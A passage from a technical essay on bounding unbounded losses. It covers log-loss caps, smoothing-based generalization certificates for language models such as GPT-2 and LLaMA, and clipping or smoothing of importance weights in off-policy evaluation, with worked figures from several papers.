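The true loss is infinite in every row. These limits exist to prevent numerical errors and do not indicate how bad a loss of 16 or 100 is. A team that reports an average log loss should therefore state the floor and check for probabilities of exactly zero.

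Forecasting contests face the same problem, since a single confident mistake could give a participant an infinite loss. The contest site Kaggle has often clipped predicted probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵ when scoring. Participants may still submit a zero, and the clipping affects only their score.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The range was formerly 1% to 99%. The largest possible log loss is therefore 6.9 nats, up from 4.6 under the older limits. These limits clip the output rather than the loss, and because the published forecast is also the scored one, forecasters gain nothing by overstating their certainty.

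Capping loses information about rare events. A forecaster who believes an event has a one in 10,000 chance has to enter one in 1,000 when that is the lowest probability allowed. If the belief is right, this raises the expected log loss by only 0.0007, but the published probability is ten times too high.

### Whether log loss needs a cap

Proofs about log loss have often imposed a floor on the probability p because the slope of −log p has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a floor, the slope is at most 1/p_min, so general theorems for losses with a limited slope apply, but that limit is usually far too large to help. Bazinet and colleagues prove one bound that multiplies the disagreement between two models' probabilities by twice the largest slope, which is 10,000 at their floor of 0.0001. Even if the two models agreed perfectly on 10,000 held-out cases, the bound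 at 99% confidence would add 9.2 nats, as much as the cap. For log loss, they therefore compare the losses directly, which requires labelled cases.

Blair Bilodeau, Dylan Foster and Daniel Roy showed in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) that regret can be bounded without a floor on the predicted probabilities. A forecaster gives a probability for each outcome in a sequence, and its *regret* is its total log loss minus that of the best expert in a class. Earlier analyses had kept the probabilities away from 0 and 1 to limit the slope of the loss.

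Bilodeau and colleagues instead use the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of −log p is 1/p², the square of the slope, so the loss curves most where it is steepest. Strong curvature limits how much a forecaster can lose by being slightly wrong, which offsets the steep slope. If approximating every expert in the class to within γ takes about exp(γ^(−k)) experts, the regret after n rounds is at most of order n^(k/(k+1)). No method can improve on this rate without further assumptions about the class. For k = 1, the regret grows like √n, so the average excess loss per round shrinks like 1/√n.

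A regret bound compares the forecaster's loss with the best expert's, so it guarantees little if all the experts are bad. If every expert gives an event probability zero and the event happens, they all have infinite loss, and the bound places no limit on the forecaster's loss. To certify the risk of one particular classifier, the team still needs a floor on the deployed model's probabilities, an assumption about the tail, or a cap on the loss.

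## Smoothing predictions in language models

A probability floor works badly for language models, because with tens of thousands of possible tokens the floored probabilities can add up to well over 1. *Prediction smoothing* avoids this by mixing the model's predictions with the uniform distribution. If the model gives a token the probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the smoothed model gives it

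p_s = (1 − α) × p + α/V,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The smoothed probabilities add up to (1 − α) + α = 1, so they form a proper distribution. None of them is below α/V, so the log loss is at most log(V/α). Smoothing changes the predictor and leaves the measure alone, so a certificate for the smoothed model's log loss covers the whole of that model's risk.

### What smoothing costs

Researchers usually report the log loss of language models in bits, using base-2 logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them loses log₂(50,257) = 15.6 bits per token. Smoothing that gives the uniform distribution a weight of α = 0.1 keeps every token's probability at or above about 0.000002, so the loss is at most about 18.9 bits.

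Smoothing can raise the loss on a token by at most log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, because the smoothed probability is at least 0.9 × p. It lowers the loss on any token whose original probability was below 1/V. For example, the loss on a token with an original probability of one in a trillion falls from 39.9 bits to 18.9.

Capping the loss at a given level by smoothing can raise the loss more for language models than for small classifiers. Bazinet and colleagues used a cap of 9.21 nats in their certificates for ten-class images, which corresponds to α = 0.001 and raises the loss by at most 0.001 nats. No value of α gives GPT-2 a cap that low, because even uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

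Suppose the team tests a fixed language model on 10,000 independent documents and defines each document's loss as its average loss per token. Each token's loss lies between log₂(1/(1 − α + α/V)) and log₂(V/α), so each document's loss does too, and Hoeffding's inequality applies.

| α | Largest possible loss (bits) | Most that smoothing can add | Hoeffding margin | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
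| 0.5 | 16.6 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 22.3 | 0.014 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.0014 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 0.00014 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Dividing α by ten adds only 3.3 bits to the largest possible loss, so the margin grows slowly as α shrinks. Smoothing has only a small downside for a fixed model on fresh data.

### Certificates from training documents

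Most research on language-model certificates uses the training data, because its aim is to explain why large models do not simply memorise what they read. Such a certificate has to hold for every model that training could have produced. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, introduced prediction smoothing for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

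R ≤ r + Δ × √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of documents, Δ is the width of the interval that contains the smoothed loss, and P(h) is a weight that the researchers assign to each possible model h before seeing the data. The weights add up to at most 1. The term log(1/P(h)) does the job of log M in a search over M candidates, except that some candidates cost more than others. A model that compresses to a file of C bits costs at most C log 2 + 2 log C nats.

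The size of the compressed model therefore determines whether the bound is useful. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. If each takes 3 bits and the training set has eight million documents, the margin at α = 0.1 is about 75 bits. With the same α and training set, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, has a margin of 1.2 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues reached such sizes with a method they call SubLoRA. They start from a random network and train only a short list of numbers, between 5,000 and 200,000 of them. A fixed random matrix expands the list into two thin matrices per layer, whose product is the change to that layer's weights. Near the end of training they round the numbers in the list to 11 or 17 distinct values. Their comparison on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also includes each of the two compression steps alone and a normally trained model with rounding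 only:

| GPT-2 small | Certificate (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only (LoRA) | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Normal training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no lower than the loss from uniform guessing. The bound of 70.76 is far above even the largest loss the smoothed model can have, which is 28.9 bits with the smallest α that Lotfi and colleagues tried, 0.0001. That maximum is itself a tighter bound, and it can be calculated without running the model.

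The compression that makes these certificates possible also lowers the models' quality. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and 10.53 bits to about 1,500. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text. Larger networks had slightly better certificates, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits for 354 to 849 million weights. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are more compressible, but the differences are at most 0.17 bits, and they tried fewer settings for the larger networks.

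### Tuning the weight after training

Changing α requires no retraining because it is applied after the network produces its probabilities. However, the guarantee must account for the search for the α that gives the smallest certificate, just as it must for the search for a cap. Lotfi and colleagues do this by treating α as part of the model h. They allow eight values, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and add the 3 bits needed to record the choice to the compressed size. For a model of 100,000 bits, this has a negligible effect on the certificate.

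The same 3 bits would have a noticeable effect for a team with a fixed model, raising log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 5.1 and the margin at α = 0.1 from 0.23 to 0.30 bits. The team can avoid this increase if each test case is a single prediction. The smoothed loss then always falls as the original probability p rises, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a bound for all values of α at once, as it does for all caps. This argument does not extend to documents, because their average loss depends on many probabilities.

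Computing the average loss on all the training data takes a long time, so Lotfi and colleagues evaluated 10,000 randomly chosen documents instead. They added a second Hoeffding margin of about 0.23 bits (at 95% confidence and α = 0.1) to account for the sampling. This reduced the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one.

### Treating each token as a data point

A training set has far more tokens than documents, but the tokens in a document depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Azuma's inequality, which covers sums in which each new term has mean zero given everything before it. Here each term is the expected loss on the next token, given the text so far, minus the actual loss. The formula has the same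 form, but m is now the number of tokens, which is 9 billion for OpenWebText. For GPT-2 small at 3 bits per weight, the margin falls from 75 bits to about 2.2.

The price is a change in what the certificate covers. The bounded quantity is

(1/m) × Σ E[ −log₂ p_s(X_i | x_<i) | x_<i ],

where x_<i is the training text before position i and X_i is a fresh draw of the next token. In words, take every position in the training text, keep what comes before it, and let the process that wrote the text choose the next token again. The certificate covers the average loss on these new tokens. It doesn't cover text whose contexts are absent from the training set, whereas the risk R averages over new contexts as well.

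How much this matters depends on how many ways a text can continue. If every context had only one possible next token, the fresh token would always equal the old one, and the certificate would cover nothing beyond the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, especially at the start of a sentence. They support this with the entropy (average uncertainty) of next-token predictions by Meta's LLaMA2-7B.

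They also report that the bounded quantity predicts performance on other tasks, with correlations of 97.9% for accuracy and 99.1% for perplexity. This is weak evidence because it comes from four sizes of GPT-2, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly across them. LLaMA2-7B also supplied the "fresh" tokens, since new continuations can't be collected from the original writers. The correlations are for the bounded quantity, not the bound itself, which gets worse as the models get better. It is 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits for GPT-2 with 124, 355 and 774 million weights.

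In some applications, users want fixed contexts. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from known sequences and ask a model which amino acid to put at the next position. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on antibody sequences with a vocabulary of 29 tokens. Their best certificate was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues also let α vary from token to token. A small extra layer uses the context to choose α for the next token, so the model can smooth its predictions less where a large loss is unlikely and more elsewhere. The range Δ then becomes the root mean square of the ranges at the individual positions. They train this layer after the rest of the model, directly on the bound, and find that varying α this way clearly beats using the best single α.

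The printed proof has a gap when α varies in this way. Azuma's inequality involves a parameter, similar to λ in Alquier's bounds, whose best value depends on the ranges. If the ranges depend on the random text, we cannot choose that value in advance. A union bound over a grid of values would close the gap. It would add only a few nats to a complexity term of millions, so the reported numbers would hardly change.

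With token-level bounds, much milder compression suffices. The best GPT-2 small that Lotfi and colleagues trained in compressed form has a certificate of 7.65 bits. It uses *Monarch matrices*, which replace each large weight matrix with a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The ordinary GPT-2 small, with its weights rounded after training, has a certificate of 7.61 bits and generates fluent text. A model that uses only the frequency of each token has a certificate of 11.3 bits, and one that predicts from only the previous token has 10.5.

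### Reading the LLaMA results

Lotfi and colleagues also computed certificates for published LLaMA models, using versions that other researchers had already rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. They used the Amber dataset, which has 1.2 trillion tokens. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
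| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 6.40 | 7.08 | 7.68 |

The main text lists 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight. The error rates beside that figure match those of the chat version in the full results, so 6.14 is probably the right number for the base model.

The largest model has the worst certificate, although the larger models have lower training loss, because the complexity term grows with the total number of bits in the weights. With α = 0.1, this term is about 1.2 bits for 7 billion weights at 2 bits each and 3.6 bits for 70 billion. Using more bits per weight worsens the certificate for the same reason. These certificates therefore don't show which model predicts text better. The chat versions do worse at every size, but this only shows that training for conversation makes a model worse at predicting web text, which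 is not what people use a chat model for.

The bound holds simultaneously for every compressible model, however its weights were obtained, so it remains valid even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what data trained these models.

### How much smoothing is best

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, keep the token-level expectation and improve the inequality. Let C be the compressed size of the model in nats, plus a negligible term for the confidence level, divided by the number of training tokens. Azuma's inequality gives a margin of Δ × √(C/2). Their inequality, which takes account of how much the loss varies, gives

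Δ × C + Σ × √C,

where Σ measures that variation and is small for a good model. If C is 1/9, the factor on Δ falls from 0.24 to 0.11.

They then find the best α exactly. Smoothing raises the training loss but lowers the largest possible loss, which the bound multiplies by C. The derivation has four steps, in nats:

1. No probability exceeds 1, so α/V is at least p × α/V. The smoothed probability is therefore at least p × (1 − α + α/V), and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −log(1 − α + α/V).
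2. Add C times the largest possible loss, log(V/α). The total cost is at most −log(1 − α + α/V) + C log V − C log α.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = C/(1 + C), apart from a factor V/(V − 1) that is practically 1. The cost at this α is at most C log V + (1 + C) log(1 + C) − C log C.
4. The last two terms together are at most √(2C).

The result is the smoothing lemma. For the best α,

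(smoothed training loss) + C × (largest smoothed loss) ≤ (original training loss) + C log V + √(2C).

C depends only on the size of the model, the rounding and the amount of data, so the researchers can compute α before looking at any losses, with no grid and no extra bits. The same rule explains the best row of their table. Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the range by C = 0.0122, so α is 0.0122/1.0122, or about 0.012.

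In the typical case that Finzi and colleagues describe, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model has one weight for every 20 training tokens, and each weight takes 3 bits. C is then about 1/9, which makes the best α equal to 0.1. The gap between the certificate and the training loss has four parts:

| Part | Size in nats |
|---|---|
| C log V | 1.22 |
| √(2C), from smoothing | 0.47 |
| Σ√C, from the variation of the loss | 0.03 |
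| Loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The first two parts make up more than 90% of the gap, and both come from the need to limit the loss. With a training loss of around 2 nats, the certificate is about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing.

Finzi and colleagues call the √(2C) term pessimistic and expect it to dominate the gap for very large models. They suggest that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. Their own third step already removes most of it when C is small, because the exact term there is about C × (1 + log(1/C)), which shrinks almost as fast as C. At C = 1/9 it is 0.36 instead of 0.47, and at C = 0.001 it is 0.008 instead of 0.045. The loss-variation term would still shrink only like √C. If Σ levels off at about 0.27, as their fit to real models suggests, that term is about a fifth as large as √(2C).

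The experiments used the openly documented Pythia models with 4 bits per weight. The certificates improved with scale, but the improvement came from the loss-variation and rounding terms, which are each a fraction of a nat. C log V and the loss added by smoothing stay constant as long as the weights per token and the bits per weight do. To argue that these also fall with scale, Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information a model takes in during training. Their estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, but it becomes smaller than the rounded model's file only at around 20 to 30 billion weights, beyond the sizes they tested.

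### A certificate from sparse features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, February 2026) proposes measuring a model's complexity by its internal features instead of its weights. The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents the language model's internal state at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The language model and the autoencoder are fixed before the test. The bound includes a penalty for the number of ways to choose a pool of P features from a dictionary of m.

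With α = 0.5 and 70,000 test sequences of 32 tokens each, the reported certificates are 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 bits for uniform guessing. Another GPT-2 run gave a certificate of 14.86 bits, which includes 7.35 bits of average loss, 0.22 for the difference between the model with and without the autoencoder, 0.23 for sequences that need features outside the pool, and 6.96 for complexity.

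The evidence that sparsity explains these numbers is poor. The pool for GPT-2 contains 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, more than 99%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the logarithm of the number of possible pools by P log(em/P), which is about 24,600 and exceeds the logarithm of the number of all subsets of the dictionary, about 17,000. The exact number of pools of this size has a logarithm of about 1,090, and using it would reduce the complexity term from 6.96 bits to about 1.5 and the certificate to about 9.4. However, the number is this small only because the pool omits so few features. With the full dictionary, the complexity term disappears and the bound becomes an ordinary test of a fixed model.

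Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the fixed model, gives a tighter certificate than theirs. They chose the pool on separate calibration data, so a Hoeffding bound on the test data would not need to correct for a search over pools. With their 70,000 sequences, its margin would be 0.07 bits, and the certificate for the smoothed GPT-2 would be below 8 bits. They defend their own certificate as an explanation of why the model generalises.

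Their comparison with random tokens also counts against the explanation. GPT-2's certificate rises to 25.23 bits on random tokens, mainly because the average loss more than doubles. The complexity term barely changes, at 6.95 bits on random tokens and 6.96 on English. Gemma's complexity term is lower because its dictionary is smaller. The autoencoder's developers chose that size, so the lower term isn't evidence that larger models have simpler internal structure.

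### The certified model and the deployed one

All these certificates for log loss apply to a smoothed model, and most apply to a model that is also compressed. The certified model can be compressed and still match the one in use, since people do run LLaMA models at 2 to 4 bits per weight. The mismatch from smoothing is harder to remove. A smoothed model draws each token uniformly from the whole vocabulary with probability α, and otherwise samples from the original model. With α = 0.1, a 500-token answer would contain about 50 random tokens, and with the α = 0.5 of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, half of the answer would be random, so no company would ship either model.

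A much smaller α makes the smoothed model nearly usable, but it loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the certificate. For the team's fixed model, going from α = 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the margin from 0.23 to 0.35 bits, and only one token in 10,000 would be random. In the typical case of Finzi and colleagues, the same change would add about 0.7 nats to the bound. One random token in 10,000 may still be unacceptable in computer code or a medical dose. Many systems do the opposite of smoothing when they generate text, setting the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. The log loss of the resulting distribution is infinite on any text that contains such a token.

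Smoothing multiplies every token's probability by the same number and adds the same constant, so it does not change which token the model ranks first. The error rate for the most probable token is therefore the same with and without smoothing, and its certificate needs no cap, as for classifiers. For LLaMA2-7B, the token-level bound of 47.5% on this error rate applies to the rounded model itself, but only for contexts from the dataset.

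For log loss, a certificate for the smoothed model gives no upper bound for the original one. With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss exceeds the original by at most 0.15 bits, but the original can exceed the smoothed loss by any amount. The exact relation, in nats, is

R = R_s + E[ log(1 − α + α/(V × p)) ],

where R_s is the risk of the smoothed model and p is the original model's probability for the token that occurred. The logarithm is positive only when p is below 1/V, and it is then at most log(1/p) − log V. So R is at most R_s plus the left-out risk of the original model at a cap of log V, the loss of uniform guessing. For GPT-2, that is the average excess over 10.8 nats. A team that wants to certify the unsmoothed model has to bound this excess separately.

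## Capping importance weights

Capping a loss lowers its average, so a guarantee about the full loss also needs a bound on the part above the cap. Capping a reward also lowers its average, but this is harmless when the goal is only to show that the average reward is at least some value. The main example is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would do.

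Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two adverts at random. The old rule shows advert A with probability 0.9 and advert B with probability 0.1, and the new rule would reverse these. The log records which advert each visitor saw and a reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Advert B would be nine times as common under the new rule, so each reward from a visitor who saw it counts nine times. A reward from a visitor who saw A counts one ninth. In general, the *importance weight* of a logged decision is

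w = p/q,

where p is the probability of that decision under the new rule and q its probability under the old one. The average of w × r over the log estimates V, the expected reward of the new rule. The estimate is correct on average because the old probability cancels. A decision that occurs in the log with probability q contributes q × (p/q) × r = p × r.

Weights become very large when the new rule favours decisions that the old rule rarely made. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.001, the weight is 900. For a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) gives an example in which the old rule takes every action with a probability of just over 0.1. A ten-step sequence can then have a weight of around ten billion, even if its total reward is between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 such sequences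 would be about 120 million.

### Why clipping is safe for a lower bound

Clipping the weighted reward X = w × r at B gives min(X, B), which is never larger than X, so its expected value is never larger than V. A lower confidence bound on the clipped mean is therefore also a lower confidence bound on V. Leaving out E[max(X − B, 0)], however large it is, only makes the bound more conservative, so the bound needs no assumption about the tail. A badly chosen cap loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

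For an upper bound on a loss, the same step is unsafe, because the clipped mean may be far below the true risk.

### What data alone can show about a mean

Upper and lower bounds on the mean differ in this way for any quantity that is never negative but has no upper limit. Markov's inequality gives a lower bound from a single observation. The observation exceeds 20 times the mean with probability at most 5%, so the mean is at least one twentieth of the observation with 95% confidence.

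More observations give better bounds. To test whether the mean is at most m, choose a number t between 0 and 1 and multiply together the factors

1 + t × (x/m − 1)

for all observations x. If the mean really is at most m, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the product when the observations are independent. By Markov's inequality, the product then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so a product of 20 or more is evidence against m. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that the test remains valid if one picks the t with the largest product after seeing the data, which Wang and Zhao had conjectured in 2003. For the ten losses in the first section, whose mean is 2.0, the test rules out every mean below about 0.49.

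*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) proves that no useful upper confidence bound on the mean of a nonnegative quantity is possible without further restrictions. The first section's example of a loss that is M in one case out of 100,000 shows why. If the quantity is unbounded in both directions, data alone cannot give a lower bound either. This follows from a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in modern form.

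Zhu and Duchi suggest using tests like theirs to certify that average revenue exceeds a target or that average spending stays within a budget. Their test can certify the revenue claim. It can also show that average spending exceeds a budget, but it cannot show that average spending stays within one unless spending has a known upper limit.

### Turning a loss into a reward

If a loss L is between 0 and 1, then 1 − L is a reward between 0 and 1. A lower bound on the mean reward under the new rule gives an upper bound on the risk. For example, if the mean reward is at least 0.85, the risk is at most 0.15. If the loss limit is K instead of 1, the reward is K − L.

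Chandak and colleagues use this step to bound the variance of a new rule's total reward. An upper bound on the variance needs an upper bound on the mean squared reward, which clipping can invalidate by lowering the mean. They therefore subtract the largest possible squared reward before weighting. The weighted quantity is then never positive, so clipping its long negative tail raises the mean and keeps the upper bound valid.

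Using K − L as a reward fails when the loss is unbounded, because K − L is negative for some cases whatever K is. Clipping log loss at 10 and using 10 − min(L, 10) as the reward gives a valid upper bound on the capped risk under the new rule, but that bound doesn't cover the part of the loss above 10. The method therefore allows unbounded weights but requires a bounded loss. The bound is also of little use when K is known but very large. If K is 1,000 and the clipped weights leave out 7% of the new rule's probability, the bound has to allow for a loss of 1,000 in that 7%, which could add as much as 70 to the risk.

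### Choosing the cap from a separate part of the log

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, combine clipping with the empirical Bernstein inequality for sequences of decisions. They scale each sequence's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the sequence's weight, and clip the result at B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ v_B − √( 2s² log(2/δ) / n ) − 7B log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

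where v_B and s² are the mean and variance of the n clipped values. The inequality requires a B fixed in advance, so they use one twentieth of the sequences to choose it. For each candidate B, they use the mean and variance of this small part to predict the bound that the other nineteen twentieths would give. They then take the B with the highest prediction and compute the actual bound from the larger part. They describe this procedure as ad hoc, but the certificate is valid however well or badly it works.

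One test of the bound used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a program learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The test estimated the value of a new rule from 100,000 sequences of 20 steps generated under an old one. The average weighted reward was 0.191, the largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was more than a billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on V |
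|---|---|
| Clipping, then empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without clipping | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding without clipping | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound to the whole sample, so it depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one. Unlike the bound of Thomas and colleagues, it requires all sequences to come from a single old rule.

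The best cap was around 100, which makes the last term of the formula only 0.009 with 95,000 sequences. Hoeffding's margin at the same cap would be 0.40, twice the estimate, so both the clipping and the finer inequality were necessary.

Their second test used a simulator of a large company's website that Adobe had built from real data. The program chose between two classes of adverts 20 times per user. The old rule averaged 0.0765 clicks per user, and the new one about 0.086. With two million logged users, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just above the old rule's value. With five million it was 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then added a million users served by the new rule and reported a bound of 0.81, which must be a misprint, since it is more than nine times the new rule's true value. A team that plans to compute the bound several times as data arrive should divide δ among those computations,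 as it would for several caps.

The bound still holds even if the old rule never takes some action that the new rule would take. The log then has no data on that action, so the estimate counts its reward as zero. Because rewards are never negative, this can only lower the estimate.

### Measuring the weight that the cap leaves out

Importance weights have a known mean, so we can use a sample to estimate how much weight lies above the cap, which we can't do for an ordinary loss. Suppose the old rule takes an action with probability q and the new rule takes it with probability p. If the old rule can take every action that the new one might take, the expected weight is the sum of q × (p/q) over all actions, which is 1. The amount by which the mean clipped weight falls below 1 is therefore the mean weight that clipping removes.

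Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, use this to bound the missing reward from both sides. They set weights above B to zero, which they call clipping and which is truncation in the terms used here. Let W_B be the expected weight after capping and V_B the expected reward computed with the capped weights. If every reward is between 0 and K, then

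V_B ≤ V ≤ V_B + K × (1 − W_B).

The capped weights cover a share W_B of the new rule's probability. The average reward over the remaining share, 1 − W_B, must be between 0 and K. The same inequality holds with true clipping, which leaves out less weight. It also holds when the old rule never takes some of the new rule's actions, since their probability is then part of 1 − W_B.

Suppose the website's team clips the weights at 20 and finds a mean clipped weight of 0.93 over its 10,000 logged decisions. Ignoring sampling error, clipping lowers the estimate of V by at most 0.07, so if the mean of clipped weight times reward is 0.60, V is between 0.60 and 0.67.

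Sampling error widens this interval. The upper limit is 1 minus the mean of clipped weight times (1 − r), so the team needs only two lower confidence bounds, one on that mean and one on the mean of the clipped weighted rewards. If the variance is 2 for the clipped weighted rewards and 1 for the clipped weighted values of 1 − r, the formula of Thomas and colleagues with δ = 0.025 for each bound gives margins of 0.062 and 0.050. The team can then say with 95% confidence that V is between 0.54 and 0.72.

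Because the weights have a known mean of 1, a team can also detect when rare events are missing from a sample. Suppose the new rule takes some action with probability 0.1 and the old rule takes it once in 100,000 decisions, so its weight is 10,000. A log of 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of not including that action. If it doesn't, the logged weights average about 0.9, and the team can infer that a tenth of the new rule's behaviour is missing from the log.

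A common alternative to clipping, *self-normalized* weighting, divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) favours it because its estimates vary little in practice and it needs no cap, which is hard to tune. But in the example it would divide by 0.9, which assumes that the missing action earns the same average reward as the others. Bottou and colleagues warn that self-normalizing gives wrong results when the old rule explores parts of the problem poorly.

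An average weight clearly above 1 suggests a different fault, which is that the logged probabilities are wrong. If the old rule took an action with probability 0.1 but the log records 0.05, every weight for that action is twice its correct size, and the lower bound on V may be too high. Clipping doesn't help with this error. Methods of this kind need the true probabilities under the old rule, and Chandak and colleagues say that theirs does not apply where hard guarantees are required and those probabilities are unknown.

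Bottou and colleagues tried their method on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing. An advert needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied these minimum scores by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on a sample of 22 million result pages. They then estimated what would have happened with other settings. A separate group of pages ran with the minimum scores about 18% lower, and the numbers of adverts and clicks and the revenue measured on those pages closely matched the estimates.

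Their interval has an inner part, K × (1 − W_B), which comes from missing weight, and an outer part, which comes from sampling error. If the inner part is wide, the team should change the old rule to try more of the actions that the new rule would take. If the outer part is wide, more data from the old rule will help. On Bing, the inner part grew sharply for settings outside the range that the random multipliers had explored.

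They set B to the fifth-largest weight in the data, which is similar to the earlier finding that the best cap for heavy-tailed losses leaves about three cases above it. They admit in a footnote that the theory requires choosing B before seeing the data. Using a small held-out part of the log to choose B, as Thomas and colleagues do, would fix this.

The team also reduced the weights themselves. Many multipliers lead to the same adverts on the page, and users respond only to what they see. The team therefore used the ratio of the probabilities of the displayed page instead of the ratio for the multiplier. This kept the average correct and narrowed the inner part of the interval considerably.

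### Smoother alternatives to clipping

Clipping treats a weighted reward of 11 and one of 1,000 alike when the cap is 10. Several methods shrink large weights gradually instead. *Exponential smoothing* replaces p/q with p/q^a for some a between 0 and 1. *Implicit exploration* uses p/(q + γ) for a small positive γ. *Logarithmic smoothing*, from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replaces the weighted reward X with

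(1/λ) × log(1 + λX).

With α = 1/λ, this is the function that Xu and colleagues used to flatten the loss in regression. The table gives the result for a reward of 1 when the new rule is certain to take the action.

| Old rule's probability | Weight | Clipping at 10 | Exponential smoothing, a = 0.7 | Implicit exploration, γ = 0.05 | Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
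| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 126 | 20 | 46 |

None of these methods ever raises a weighted reward, so they all err on the safe side for a lower bound.

Logarithmic smoothing has no upper limit, but its guarantee has a short proof. The product of 1 + λX over n independent cases has an expected value of (1 + λV)^n, which is at most exp(nλV). By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/δ times this value with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn gives

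V ≥ v_λ − log(1/δ)/(λn)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where v_λ is the average of the smoothed rewards. The proof needs X to be nonnegative and nothing else. For 10,000 cases and λ = 0.01, the margin is 0.03. If the second moment of X is 4, smoothing lowers the average by at most another 0.02. The total is about the same as the 0.049 from Maurer's bound, but the team doesn't have to know the second moment.

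The proof requires the team to fix λ in advance. For a single rule, Zhu and Duchi's theorem removes this requirement, because each λ corresponds to one value of t in their product. The team can therefore compute the bound for every λ and report the highest, still with 95% confidence.

Sakhi and colleagues use costs between −1 and 0, so their risk is minus the expected reward, and their upper bound on risk is a lower bound on reward. Their result is therefore consistent with the general rule, but it does not apply to positive losses.

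The comparison of the bounds used a classification dataset converted into a decision problem with logged data. The figures are the distance between each bound and the true value, as a share of the true value.

| Method | 256 cases | 16,384 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping with empirical Bernstein | 0.917 | 0.138 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.041 |
| Clipping with the bound of Sakhi and colleagues | 0.364 | 0.049 |
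| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.035 |

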